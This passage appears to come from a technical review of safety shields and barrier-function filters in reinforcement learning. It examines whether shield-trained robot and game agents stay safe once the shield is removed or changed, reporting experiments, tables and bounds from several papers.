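The control groups give a better idea of how much results vary by chance. Hamilton and colleagues trained a new group of unshielded agents for each type of shield, and by design these groups differed only in the shield used for testing. When tested without a shield, their success rates still ranged from 0.20 to 0.47. Chance could therefore easily account for the contribution of 0.11 from training with the implicit simplex shield, but probably not for the 0.48 from training with the ASIF shields.

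Hamilton and colleagues also found dependence on the shield more often with PPO than with SAC. The two are hard to compare because the SAC agents docked in at most 11% of episodes in any test, so removing the shield could not lower their success rate much. The researchers note that the reward values had been chosen with PPO in mind. The SAC agents' violations still suggest dependence. In the two-dimensional task, SAC agents trained with the implicit simplex shield and no penalty broke the speed limit on about 62% of steps when the shield was removed, compared with 32% for SAC agents that had never trained with a shield.

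### Snake without its shield

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues tested shield removal in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each snake wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by making the other snake crash into it. At each crossing, the shield uses model checking to block corridors whose collision risk exceeds a threshold.

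Könighofer and colleagues trained deep Q-learning agents for 270,000 steps in four ways. One agent had no shield, and another had a shield with a risk threshold of 0.01. The other two had what they call an *informed shield*, which gives the agent a reward of −100 for each blocked action. One informed shield also used the 0.01 threshold, and the other blocked only actions with a collision risk above 0.5.

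The main experiment used rewards that encouraged aggressive play. The agent earned 10 points for an apple and 100 for a win, and it lost 100 for a defeat and 50 for a tie. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict shield.

| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Drop | Mean reward without shield | Mean reward with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
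| No shield | 870 | 913 | 43 | 78.1 | 96.0 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 | 208 | 39.1 | 93.3 |
| Informed, strict | 776 | 919 | 143 | 60.3 | 97.5 |
| Informed, permissive | 741 | 925 | 184 | 45.1 | 96.9 |

The agents performed almost equally well with the shield on, but when it was removed, every shield-trained agent won fewer games than the control agent, which had trained without it. The control won 43 fewer games without the shield than with it, and the shield-trained agents' drops were 100 to 165 wins larger.

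The shield-trained agents had also learned a riskier style. They tried to win by cutting off the other snake instead of eating apples and keeping away from it. Cutting off a snake requires getting close to it, which is much less dangerous when a shield blocks moves that would cause a collision.

Könighofer and colleagues also trained more cautious agents, which earned 30 for each apple and 100 for winning by eating apples, but nothing extra for cutting off the opponent. Every 10,000 training steps, they tested the current policy in 1,000 unshielded games. The shield-trained agents again had more collisions than the agent trained without a shield, although the strict informed shield reduced them considerably. The gap was larger for the aggressive agents.

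The timing of the penalty may explain the informed agents' problem. An unshielded agent loses points when it crashes, while the informed shield penalises an action that could lead to a crash several moves later. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that this makes the safety rule harder to learn.

The differences between these agents are too large to come from luck in the test games, since chance would typically change a win rate by only about 1.5 percentage points over 1,000 games. But Könighofer and colleagues don't report repeating the training with other seeds, so luck in training could explain part of the differences. The similar results with cautious and aggressive rewards make that less likely.

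### Removing a mask from a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón removed the masks from their trained PPO agents in the resource-harvesting game described earlier. The masks blocked choices such as giving orders to an empty square. The table shows averages over four seeds.

| Map size | Return with mask | Return without mask | Orders to an invalid unit per game, without mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
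| 10 × 10 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 |

A game lasts at most 200 steps, so the agents wasted most of their turns on the three larger maps. They still harvested some resources, and on those maps they did much better than agents trained without a mask and penalized for invalid choices, whose average score never exceeded 1. On the smallest map, the best penalty-trained agents scored 40, more than the mask-trained agents did without their mask.

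The problem gets worse with more masked options because their scores receive no gradient. Suppose two units are available and the agent has learned to choose the better one 90% of the time. Their scores could be 1.1 and −1.1. If the network kept separate scores for each state, every masked square would still have its starting score, say 0. Without the mask, the agent would choose one of the two available units only 19% of the time on the smallest map, which has 14 other squares, and 0.6% of the time on the largest, which has 574.

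The real agents did better than this. The network shares its weights across states, so it can learn in one state that a square with a worker is worth choosing and apply that in another. Invalid choices also do less harm than unsafe ones, since an invalid order usually just wastes a turn, while an unsafe choice may leave a robot unable to continue.

### Robots that relied on a collision filter

In a recent test by Gadipudi and colleagues, three simulated robots start on a circle and have to reach the opposite side, past each other and four obstacles. Each robot controls its acceleration and senses only its surroundings. During training, a central control barrier function (CBF) filter corrects all the robots' actions together.

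The next table shows the results without the filter, averaged over three seeds with 100 episodes each. *Implicit Q-learning* (IQL) trains the policy to imitate executed actions, giving more weight to actions that turned out better than expected. The extra training used examples of how the filter would respond in artificial states close to a collision.

| Training with the filter | Episodes with a collision | Robots that reached their goal |
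|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 99.9% |
| SAC with near-collision states | 0% | 95.4% |
| IQL with near-collision states | 0% | 93.4% |

Without the safety filter, the SAC robots completed their task perfectly but collided in almost every episode. Counting only goals would not have revealed their dependence on the filter. Gadipudi and colleagues attribute this to action aliasing, in which the critic can overvalue unsafe proposed actions because the filter corrects their consequences.

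In a test of the same policies with 16 robots and two obstacles, both SAC and IQL robots collided in every episode without the extra near-collision states. With those states, the collision rates were 13% for SAC and 7% for IQL. The IQL robots without the extra states had seemed fairly independent of the filter in the training layout, but they failed completely in crowded situations that their training data didn't cover.

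The comparison shows that agents can train with a filter and later do without it. It has no control group that trained without a filter, so it doesn't show how often robots trained that way would collide in the same crossings. *CBF-RL* also claims that a robot can do without its filter after training. Its humanoid robot climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without a filter after training with both a filter and a reward that favoured safe actions.

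All these experiments involve simulated or physical machines, or characters in games. None trains a language-model agent with some of its tool calls blocked and then runs it without the block, so they don't show how strongly such an agent would depend on the block.

### Why agents become dependent

The two carts in task B illustrate *indifference*. The reward does not favour 4 over 10, so the agent's starting point and chance determine where it ends up. Masking has a similar effect. If indifference were the only cause, even a small intervention penalty could solve the problem, provided the agent could detect it. The informed Snake agents received a large penalty and still did worse than the unshielded agent, so something else must have contributed there.

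An agent can also learn to *prefer* unsafe proposals because its rewards come from the actions as corrected by the shield. The capped cart does this when it aims past the limit to offset its exploration noise. This is sensible while the shield is in place, but the learned behaviour relies on protection that the cart loses when the shield is removed.

Credit can also spread to earlier actions. In an invented Snake example, suppose approaching the opponent leads to a crossing with one safe exit and one fatal exit. With the shield, the agent always takes the safe exit and then wins 90% of the time. If a win is worth 100 and a loss −100, the approach is worth 80 on average. Eating apples is worth 70, so the agent learns to approach. Without the shield, an agent that has never learned to tell the exits apart would choose the fatal one half the time. The approach would then be worth $0.5\times80+0.5\times(-100)=-10$.

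The agent in this example also has *missing experience*. It has never taken the fatal exit, so it has no data on what happens there. In continuous tasks, one unsafe action can take the agent into states that the shield never let it visit, where its policy has to extrapolate. Gadipudi and colleagues point out that the unshielded system leaves the path it would have followed with the shield only when the policy proposes an action that violates the filter's conditions. Indifference or misplaced credit can therefore cause the first unsafe action, after which missing experience can prevent the agent from recovering.

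The robot experiment most directly supports the missing-experience explanation, because adding near-collision states reduced the IQL robots' collisions from 8% to 0% in the training layout and from 100% to 7% with 16 robots. The cause of the SAC robots' collisions is less certain. Gadipudi and colleagues attribute them to the critic overvaluing unsafe proposals, but robots that simply headed for their goals and left all avoidance to the filter would also collide in most of these crossings. Switching to IQL doesn't show which explanation is right, because IQL both avoids valuing untested proposals and trains the policy to imitate the filter's corrections.

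Some of the docking agents' problems came simply from their reward. Without a penalty, the reward didn't include the speed limit, so agents had little reason to obey it once the shield was removed. Even agents trained with this reward and no shield broke the limit on 45% of steps.

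## Training agents that stay safe without the shield

Some shields, like the filter that coordinates 20 robots, are too slow to run in a finished system. A shield may also need information that is available only in a simulator. In *CBF-RL*, the filter that teaches a humanoid robot to climb stairs uses the distance from its foot to the next stair. The real robot climbs by sensing its own joints, not the terrain, so it couldn't run that filter.

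Other shields are too cautious. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes a rover that has to cross a grid without emptying its battery. The shield sends the rover back to recharge just before it could get stranded. In very short episodes, the shielded rover never reached its goal, while an unshielded one often got there in under 13 steps by risking an empty battery. A designer who can tolerate an empty battery might want to train with this shield and then remove it. The paper adds that a policy is easier to verify formally when the analysis doesn't have to include the shield.

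Even if the shield stays on, an agent that rarely needs it provides a second layer of protection.

### Removing the shield gradually

Carr and colleagues gradually expose a shielded agent to the results of its unsafe actions. They first train with the shield always on, then apply it with probability $p$, which they lower from 1 to 0 as training continues. When the shield is off and the agent takes an unsafe action, it receives the negative reward. Their shield works by masking unsafe actions, so the scores of those actions first receive a gradient when the shield is off.

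They tested this on six grid tasks, such as reaching an exit while avoiding traps or patrolling robots. The agent can't observe its exact position, so a separate program keeps a list of every state it could be in, and the shield uses this list to decide which actions to allow. Agents trained with REINFORCE for 5,000 episodes, and the removal began after 1,000. The table gives the number of violations, averaged over the six tasks, counting at most one per episode.

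| Training | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

When the shield was removed suddenly, agents committed about half as many violations after training as agents that had never had one. Removing it gradually led to far fewer violations, and the agents' reward stayed close to that of agents that kept the shield.

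The size of the gap is surprising, because gradual removal doesn't obviously reduce the number of crashes an agent needs to learn from. Suppose an agent proposes one fatal action per episode and needs ten crashes to unlearn it. After a sudden removal, it crashes in each of the next ten episodes. If $p$ instead falls steadily to 0 over 1,000 episodes, the agent still crashes ten times, but the crashes are spread over about 141 episodes, and $p$ is still 0.86 at the tenth.

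With gradual removal, the crashes are mixed in with 131 crash-free episodes. This may help because REINFORCE, as a policy gradient method, learns most from a mixture of good and bad episodes. After a sudden removal, nearly every episode may end badly, which gives the agent little to compare and may also make it unlearn good behavior. A slow schedule also prevents violations directly, because it keeps the shield on for much of the remaining training.

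The method's drawback is that some violations actually happen. Twenty-seven crashes are harmless in a grid simulation but probably too many for an expensive robot.

In the experiment that compares the reward under the two removal schedules, the policy received the list of possible states as an input. Producing that list requires the model behind the shield, so these agents still needed the model after the shield was removed.

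Fading out the shield also teaches an agent little about rare accidents. In one of the six tasks, the shield blocks actions that have only a very small chance of causing a collision. Carr and colleagues found that unshielded agents took such actions and rarely collided. An agent whose shield fades out would have the same experience, and could finish training without a collision but still in the habit of taking small risks.

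### Filtering with a barrier-based reward

*CBF-RL* takes the opposite approach and leaves the filter on throughout training. The agent never finds out what a collision is like, but the reward tells it how its proposals compare with the filter's corrections. Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy proposes a velocity $v$.
2. The program checks the CBF condition $\nabla h^\top v\ge-\alpha h$, where $h$ measures the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall.
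3. If the proposal violates the condition, the filter projects it to the closest permitted velocity, $v_{\text{safe}}$. With one constraint this takes a single formula, so thousands of simulations can run in parallel.
4. The simulated robot moves at $v_{\text{safe}}$.
5. PPO updates the policy with the task reward plus a safety reward.

Before weighting, the safety reward is

$$r_{\text{cbf}}=\max\big(\nabla h^\top v+\alpha h,\ 0\big)+\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert v-v_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)-1.$$

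The exponential part penalizes the agent according to how far the filter moves its proposed action. The penalty is zero when the filter leaves the action unchanged and approaches −1 as the correction grows. With the paper's setting of $\sigma=0.5$, it is −0.63 for a correction of 0.5, −0.98 for a correction of 1, and practically −1 for anything larger. The penalty therefore has almost no slope for actions far outside the safe set, much like a constant penalty.

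The first part of the term, as printed, is a bonus, although the paper describes the whole term as a penalty for activating the filter. The bonus is zero when the proposed action violates the condition and grows with the margin by which the action satisfies it. An agent can therefore earn a larger bonus by staying further from obstacles than the filter requires. That extra distance could matter a great deal once the filter is removed, because an agent that operates exactly at the limit has no margin for its own errors.

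The researchers trained four variants on a two-dimensional navigation task with random obstacles and goals, and tested them in 1,000 random layouts. For the two variants trained with the filter, they ran the tests both with and without it.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, no filter | not tested | 51.4% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
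| Filter only | 98.8% | markedly lower |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Agents trained with only the filter came to depend on it and did markedly worse without it. When training also included the safety reward, removing the filter lowered the agents' success rate by only about six percentage points.

The safety reward accounts for nearly all of the improvement over ordinary training in the last column. Adding the filter to it raised success from 91.9% to 92.7%, a difference that could easily come from the choice of test layouts. The filter helped more when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion. In that case, agents trained with both succeeded 91.7% of the time when run without a filter, compared with 87.6% for agents trained with the reward alone. The filter also prevented violations during training and made learning faster, which would justify using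 it on a real machine.

This method loses very little safety during training. The guarantee assumes continuous time, but the simulation moves in small steps, so $h$ can fall slightly below zero. This error provably disappears as the steps get shorter. All the training took place in simulation, so no real robot was at risk.

Policies trained with both the filter and the safety reward then ran on a Unitree G1 humanoid without further training. The robot steered around obstacles even when its operator's velocity command pointed straight at them, and it climbed wooden stairs and outdoor concrete ones. On stairs 30 centimetres high, a policy trained without the filter and safety reward caught its foot and stumbled, while the policy trained with both climbed up and down. These demonstrations don't give a failure rate, but in the navigation test, the best agents failed in 73 of 1,000 layouts with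 the filter off and in 10 with it on.

### Introducing the shield late

An agent could also experience unsafe outcomes at the start of training, before the shield starts working. The agent in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) does this because its shield relies on a *world model*, a neural network that must first learn from experience to predict what will happen next and whether it will be unsafe. For each proposed action, the shield simulates up to 20 possible futures in this model and overrides the action if too many contain a violation.

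An untrained model might label every state unsafe, and the shield would then block the exploration that could correct the mistake. He et al. therefore use a *shield introduction schedule*. On a grid where the agent collects targets and avoids red squares, the shield was off for the first 10 episodes. It was then on in every third episode until episode 20, in every second one until episode 30, and always after that. In a second task, where a car has to stop close to a cliff edge, the shield came on after 60 episodes. The agent received a fixed negative reward for real violations and for actions the shield overrode.

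The next table compares these agents with unshielded agents and with agents whose shield used the real simulator to look ahead from the start. Each cell gives the total violations during training, then the average per test episode, over five training runs.

| Task | Learned shield, introduced late | No shield | Simulator-based shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | 1,262; 0.30 | 2,306; 2.25 | 0; 0 |
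| Changing grids | 14,018; 4.50 | 15,309; 33.7 | 0; 0 |
| Car, controls stick 10% of the time | 58; 0 | 90; 0 | 24; 0 |
| Car, controls stick 50% of the time | 92; 0.18 | 158; 0.54 | 80; 0.22 |

The method gives up a lot of safety during training. On the changing grids, it prevented only 8% of the violations that unshielded agents committed. He et al. call this a necessary sacrifice when the shield has to learn what is unsafe, unless the shield can train somewhere else first.

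The test results don't show that the agents could stay safe without the shield, because the learned shield was also on during the tests. The agents may depend on it less than usual, since they had crashed many times and been penalized for every override, but testing this would require running the same agents with the shield off. The evidence for the schedule is also limited. In the first 100 episodes on the fixed grid, agents with a schedule earned more reward than agents whose shield was on from the beginning, but He and colleagues didn't compare other schedules.

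He and colleagues tested each agent's world model by using it to predict a sequence of images. The model trained behind the simulator-based shield did worse than their own. They suggest that it had trouble representing unsafe states because the agent had never entered one.

### Retraining on simulated unsafe outcomes

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, use the simulated outcomes of blocked actions to correct a neural controller while it is in service. They call an action *unrecoverable* if, one step later, the backup controller could no longer guarantee safety. The procedure is:

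1. The neural controller runs the system until it proposes an unrecoverable action.
2. The backup takes over, and the program simulates one step of what the blocked action would have done.
3. The program stores the blocked action, the simulated next state and a large negative reward.
4. While the backup is in charge, the neural controller keeps making proposals that nobody executes. The program simulates and stores each of them, with some random noise added, and retrains the controller at every step.
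5. The neural controller gets control back when the system is far enough from danger, or when a simulation shows that it won't soon trigger another override.

This version never stores the backup's actions, unlike the one Hamilton and colleagues define under the same name. Phan and colleagues worried that storing them would lead the controller to imitate the backup and perform worse.

In a rover experiment, the controller first trained with DDPG for 5 million steps to reach a target among 12 fixed obstacles. It then ran with the shield from 10,000 random starting points and triggered an override in 456 of those runs, which led to about 71,000 retraining updates. The table shows how successive versions of the controller performed without the shield, each from the same 1,000 starting points.

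| Retraining updates | Runs with an unrecoverable action | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 970 |

Another 3 million steps of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because the updates concentrated on situations where the controller had just failed. An insulin controller that Phan and colleagues had deliberately undertrained improved even more. It proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards.

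They also compared ways of handling unsafe proposals in initial training, using a pendulum and two algorithms, DDPG and TRPO. When the program replaced each unsafe action and stored the replacement, the finished controllers proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 unshielded tests. When it instead stored the unsafe action with a penalty and ended the episode safely, the finished controllers never proposed one. The two methods differed in the stored action, the penalty and the end of the episode, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered most. Storing the replacement doesn't always lead to such poor results, as Hamilton and colleagues' SAC pendulum agents showed.

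The method does not make the real system less safe, as long as the simulation and the backup are correct. It only has to predict one step accurately, which is much easier than predicting a whole episode.

A controller with no failures in 1,000 independent test runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That isn't negligible for an insulin pump that makes thousands of such runs. This limit applies only to conditions like those in the test. The rover's obstacles stayed in the same places during training and testing, and Phan and colleagues note that the controller performed well, but not perfectly, with new layouts.

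### A bound on the risk without the shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents a method called SAILR, supported by a proof as well as experiments. SAILR estimates how much more likely failure becomes if the agent's action is used instead of the backup policy's. If the increase is too large, the backup takes over and steers the system to safety. The training data leaves out the backup's actions and records the episode as ending at the intervention with a reward of −1.

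To the agent, then, an override looks like a crash. All other rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an early end always costs it something. (In a task that charges the agent for every step, an agent might provoke an override to stop the charges.)

Let $F(\pi)$ be the discounted probability that policy $\pi$ fails without a shield, and let $\mu$ be the backup policy. If the learned policy $\hat\pi$ comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in this modified task, then

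$$F(\hat\pi)\le F(\mu)+\varepsilon.$$

The agent alone is almost as safe as the backup, provided it has learned the modified task almost perfectly. Its return is also close to that of any comparison policy $\pi^*$:

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma}P(\pi^*)+\varepsilon,$$

where $P(\pi^*)$ is the probability that $\pi^*$ would trigger an override. A shield that often blocks the best policy therefore weakens the promise about performance.

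The first inequality is useful only when $\varepsilon$ is very small. With $\gamma=0.99$, the highest possible return is 100. An agent that falls 1% short of that has $\varepsilon=1$, and the inequality then allows a failure probability of 1, so it guarantees nothing. Keeping the added risk below 1% requires $\varepsilon=0.01$, or one ten-thousandth of the highest return. Deep reinforcement learning algorithms don't guarantee getting this close to the optimum, so in practice the case for removing the shield still depends on tests. Wagener and colleagues report that PPO agents trained this way on simulated robots performed well and ran safely without interventions. The agents also had far fewer violations during training than with standard methods, because the backup was always available.

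### The case for leaving the shield on

Some researchers prefer to keep the shield on after training. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses shields specifically for deployment, because a policy can prove unsafe when it moves from a simulator to a real robot. The shield is designed to let the system execute only safe actions, whatever the policy has learned. The paper acknowledges that this can force the agent into poor choices in dangerous situations and cause oscillation at the edge of the safe set, and it responds by improving the shield.

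*Turning Safety into Competence* also keeps its filter on, but that filter is a learned approximation. A neural network estimates which actions are safe, and a learned fallback policy takes over if the program finds no safe action near the proposed one. Leaving this kind of filter on probably reduces failures, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that a verified shield does.

The results above support keeping a shield wherever it can run. The best *CBF-RL* agents failed about seven times as often without their filter as with it, and even Phan and colleagues' retrained rover proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 of 1,000 runs. Their architecture keeps the shield and retrains the agent so that overrides are rare.

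Training an agent to stay safe without the shield is still worthwhile in that case, although the benefit of two layers is easy to overstate. If their failures are independent, an agent that proposes something unsafe in 0.8% of runs and a shield that misses 1% of unsafe proposals will both fail in only 0.008% of runs. But an agent that learned from the shield's model is likely to make its mistakes where that model is wrong, and the shield won't catch those mistakes.

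## When the shield or the environment changes after training

An agent can face conditions it didn't train in even when it runs with a shield. A designer may add the shield only after training, an engineer may replace it with a looser one, or the environment may change while the shield stays the same.

### Adding a shield to a finished policy

If an engineer adds the limit in the earlier two-pump example only after training, the agent's return falls from 10 to 5. One point of that drop is unavoidable, since the best safe settings earn 9. The agent loses the other 4 because it never learned to compensate for the limit.

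In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured this kind of loss on a simulated quadrotor that has to fly a figure-eight in 5 seconds. The drone earns up to 1 point per step for staying close to the path, for a maximum return of 250. The position limits are 5% smaller than the figure, so a drone that follows the path exactly breaks them.

Some PPO agents trained without the filter, either with no penalty or with a penalty for every step outside the limits. For the other agents, the researchers made three changes to training:

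- A predictive filter corrected the agent's actions, while PPO recorded the proposals.
- The reward included a penalty equal to a weight $\alpha$ times the squared size of the correction.
- Every episode started in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan.

They trained each version with five random seeds and tested it from 100 starting states. The last column shows the input rate, which measures chattering.

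| Training | Return without filter | Return with filter | Input rate with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 222.1 | 200.2 | 16.4 |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 222.2 | 210.3 | 4.7 |
| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 206.8 | 199.1 | 3.2 |
| All three changes, $\alpha=1$ | 31.2 | 214.1 | 7.5 |
| All three changes, $\alpha=10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |

Adding the filter lowered the score of the agents in the top row by 22 points. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because the filter keeps the drone away from the ends of the figure. But the agents with $\alpha=1$ earned 214.1 with the same filter, so about 14 of the 22 points were avoidable.

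Agents trained with a small violation penalty but without the filter recovered 10 of those 14 points. Most of the avoidable loss therefore seems to come from not having learned the limits, which an agent can learn without a filter. The remaining 4-point gap is weak evidence that practice with the filter helps, since the standard deviations are about 14. Starting episodes in safe states could also explain the gap, because it improved the return considerably and the test used such states too.

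Training with the filter saved data but not necessarily time. The agents with all three changes passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than the agents in the top row, but each step took five times as long, so they needed about twice as much time in simulation.

The researchers then flew a real miniature quadrotor twice around a figure-eight. The highest possible return was 375. Agents trained without a filter or penalty averaged 263.5 over five flights. The best filter-trained agents averaged 316.1, but agents trained with only a violation penalty came close, at 311.7, and had a lower input rate (144 compared with 200).

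A shield added after training can also improve performance. The Snake agent that had trained without a shield won more games with one, and some of Hamilton and colleagues' docking agents benefited too. In those tasks, an unsafe move often ruins the task as well, so correcting it helps the agent. On the figure-eight, however, the drone earned the most by flying past the limits. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies reporting that a policy may repeatedly attempt unsafe actions if its design doesn't account for the filter.

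### The same shield in a changed environment

Suppose rain makes the road slippery and the cart's true speed limit falls from 4 to 3.5, but the shield still caps the speed at 4.

| Policy | Proposed speed | Executed speed | Shield intervenes | Cart breaks the new limit | Speed with a corrected cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A, at the best speed | 3 | 3 | never | never | 3 |
| Task A, stuck on the flat stretch | 7 | 4 | every step | every step | 3.5 |
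| Task B, at the cap | 4 | 4 | never | every step | 3.5 |
| Task B, beyond the cap | 10 | 4 | every step | every step | 3.5 |

The task A agent at 3 stays safe because its task gives it no reason to go faster. Both task B agents have learned to drive at the cap, so they violate the new limit at every step, one of them without ever triggering the shield.

With a corrected cap, all four policies are safe, so the shield's model caused the violations. The policies determined only how often they happened. The same is true of any strict shield: if its model and its information about the state are correct, no proposal can cause a violation. (A shield that tolerates some risk is different, because an action it allows can go wrong even when its model is right.)

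A tester can separate the two kinds of failure by running the same policy with different shields and different policies with the same shield. The tester also has to know which actions were really safe. A simulator can supply this information, but it may be unavailable on a real machine.

Many filters allow for model errors, but their guarantee then depends on those errors staying within a set bound. For the real quadrotor, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues set the bound at 0.0515, the average error plus three standard deviations, although the largest error they had measured was 0.1267. Their filter could also exceed the limits, with a penalty, when it had no other solution.

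Before these flights, the agents trained in a simulator with randomly varied dynamics. With the filter active, they broke the constraints on 11.9% of training steps with a correction penalty of $\alpha=0.1$ and on 2.7% with $\alpha=10$. The filter's design was the same in both cases, so the difference probably comes from the policies, although the rates varied a lot between runs.

A wrong model can make a shield's correction harmful. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes a projection that uses a simulator to calculate how to make an action safer. If the real robot responds differently, the correction can point in an inconsistent direction. To address this, the paper uses a network that estimates safety directly from the state and the action. The network learns from recorded steps, so it can pick up differences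 from the simulator's model if they appear in the data.

### A shield that adapts to new dynamics

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, built a shield that updates its model while a robot runs. The model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions $g_i$ that neural networks learned in advance:

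$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_i b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t).$$

The functions stay fixed, and the program keeps adjusting the weights $b_i$ to fit the steps it has observed. The weights therefore reflect the current friction or mass, and the policy also receives them as input. When the robot gets close to a hazard, the shield works as follows:

1. It draws several actions from the policy and predicts where each would lead.
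2. It scores each action by its predicted distance from danger, minus a margin that grows with recent prediction errors.
3. It picks at random from the highest-scoring actions that pass. If none pass, it executes the one with the highest score.

Kwon and colleagues trained robots with gravity, mass, friction, damping and inertia drawn from a range of 0.3 to 1.7, then tested them with values of 0.15 to 0.3 and 1.7 to 2.5, and with more obstacles. They compared the shield alone, a training objective that discourages risky actions, and both together. In the new conditions, the combination balanced high return and few violations most consistently, and either part alone did somewhat worse. The full system increased running time by 5% to 45%.

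Their theorem limits the long-run share of steps with a violation to

$$\delta+\bar\epsilon(1-\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the probability that a prediction error exceeds the margin and $\bar\epsilon$ accounts for steps on which the shield finds no safe action. The experiments used $\delta=2\%$. Even with $\bar\epsilon=0$, this would allow about 20 violations in 1,000 steps. The margin also has to keep up with the real errors, and Kwon and colleagues warn that the shield may fail in extreme conditions that its training data cover poorly.

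The comparison shows that both the shield and the training objective help, but not whether a particular violation came from a bad prediction or from a policy that led the agent somewhere it should have avoided. It also doesn't include the same shield with frozen weights, so it's unclear how much of the benefit comes from adaptation and how much from having any shield with a safety margin.

### Errors in the state estimate

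A shield with a perfect model of the dynamics can still fail if it receives the wrong state. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, using a simulated robot that stands in for an aircraft on a taxiway. A neural network estimates the robot's position and heading from camera images, choosing from 15 combinations. An ordinary shield looks up the safe actions for the network's best guess.

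Their shield uses *conformal prediction*, which replaces the guess with a set of states that contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set.

A program calculated the outcomes for three policies. One always took the worst action the shield allowed, one took a random allowed action, and one took the safest. The worst-case policy isolates the shield's effect, because no trained agent behind the same shield could fail more often. Conformal prediction generally made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway. However, the shield sometimes allowed no action at all, which never happened with the ordinary shield. At a setting of 95%, the robot still completed more of its runs than with the ordinary shield. At higher settings, it got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs than with the ordinary shield.

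The 95% holds only if the images used for calibration resemble those the robot sees later. A new policy can break this assumption by visiting different parts of the taxiway, even if the camera and the network stay the same.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, distinguish a change in policy from a change in perception. A new policy changes how often the robot visits each place but not how often its perception network makes a mistake there, whereas fog changes the mistake rates. Their shield estimates a separate range for each mistake rate in each state, so a new policy doesn't invalidate the ranges. The shield can also work in fog, as long as the new rates stay within those ranges.

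The shield combines these ranges with the robot's past actions and observations to estimate the probability that an action is safe. In one worked example, it can only place that probability between 54% and 87%. It uses the lower figure, so it blocks the action if the designer requires at least 60%.

Scarbro and Mangal tested several shields with the same trained controller, with 200 runs per setting. The table compares their shield with one that uses a single estimate for each mistake rate. For each shield, it shows the safety threshold that gave the fewest failures.

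| Task | Mistake rates | Failed | Got stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiway | Single estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Taxiway | Ranges | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Grid with obstacles | Single estimates | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Grid with obstacles | Ranges | 6% | 80% | 14% |

Using ranges reduced failures by 10 percentage points on both tasks, but on the grid, many runs that would have finished safely got stuck instead. When the researchers chose the thresholds to maximise safe runs, the less cautious shields usually did better. On a cart-pole task, where each observation almost identifies the state, 97% to 99% of runs finished safely with every shield.

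The failures in this experiment can be attributed to the shields' information about the state, because the controller was the same throughout and the shields used the exact dynamics. Given the true state as well, the shields would have allowed only actions that kept the system safe. The controller seems to have trained without a shield, so the results don't show whether an agent could learn to avoid getting stuck.

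The formal guarantee is much weaker over a whole task than for a single step. If every allowed action is safe with probability at least $\beta$, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for $H$ steps in these tasks is $\beta^H$. With the strictest threshold tested, 0.95, and the taxiway task's 20 steps, that is 36%. The guarantee also requires the true mistake rates to lie within the estimated ranges.

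### Loosening the shield

Suppose an engineer finds that the cart is safe at speeds up to 6 and raises the cap from 4 to 6. In task B, the agent that proposes 4 gains nothing, while the agent that proposes 10 speeds up to 6 at once. In task A, the agent stuck at proposing 7 also speeds up to 6, and its reward falls from −1 to −9. The new shield is correct, so the loss comes from a flaw in the policy, which the old shield had hidden by reducing the proposed speed of 7 to 4.

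An engineer can look for such surprises before changing the shield by running the agent's recorded action proposals through the new shield. This shows the first action that would change, but not what the agent would do in the new states that follow.

If an off-policy agent keeps learning after the change, some of its old data will be wrong. In task B, a record may show that proposing 7 earned 4, but with the new cap the same proposal would earn 6. Records of executed actions remain correct.

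*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests that a shield could tighten its risk threshold when an agent approaches unsafe regions and relax it as the agent improves. Each adjustment changes the agent's environment, so the usual convergence argument can apply only once the adjustments stop.

Some changes are harmless. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained their agents with a filter that minimised only the next correction and tested them with one that minimised the next two. The change reduced chattering for all the agents.

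### Shields that learn from data

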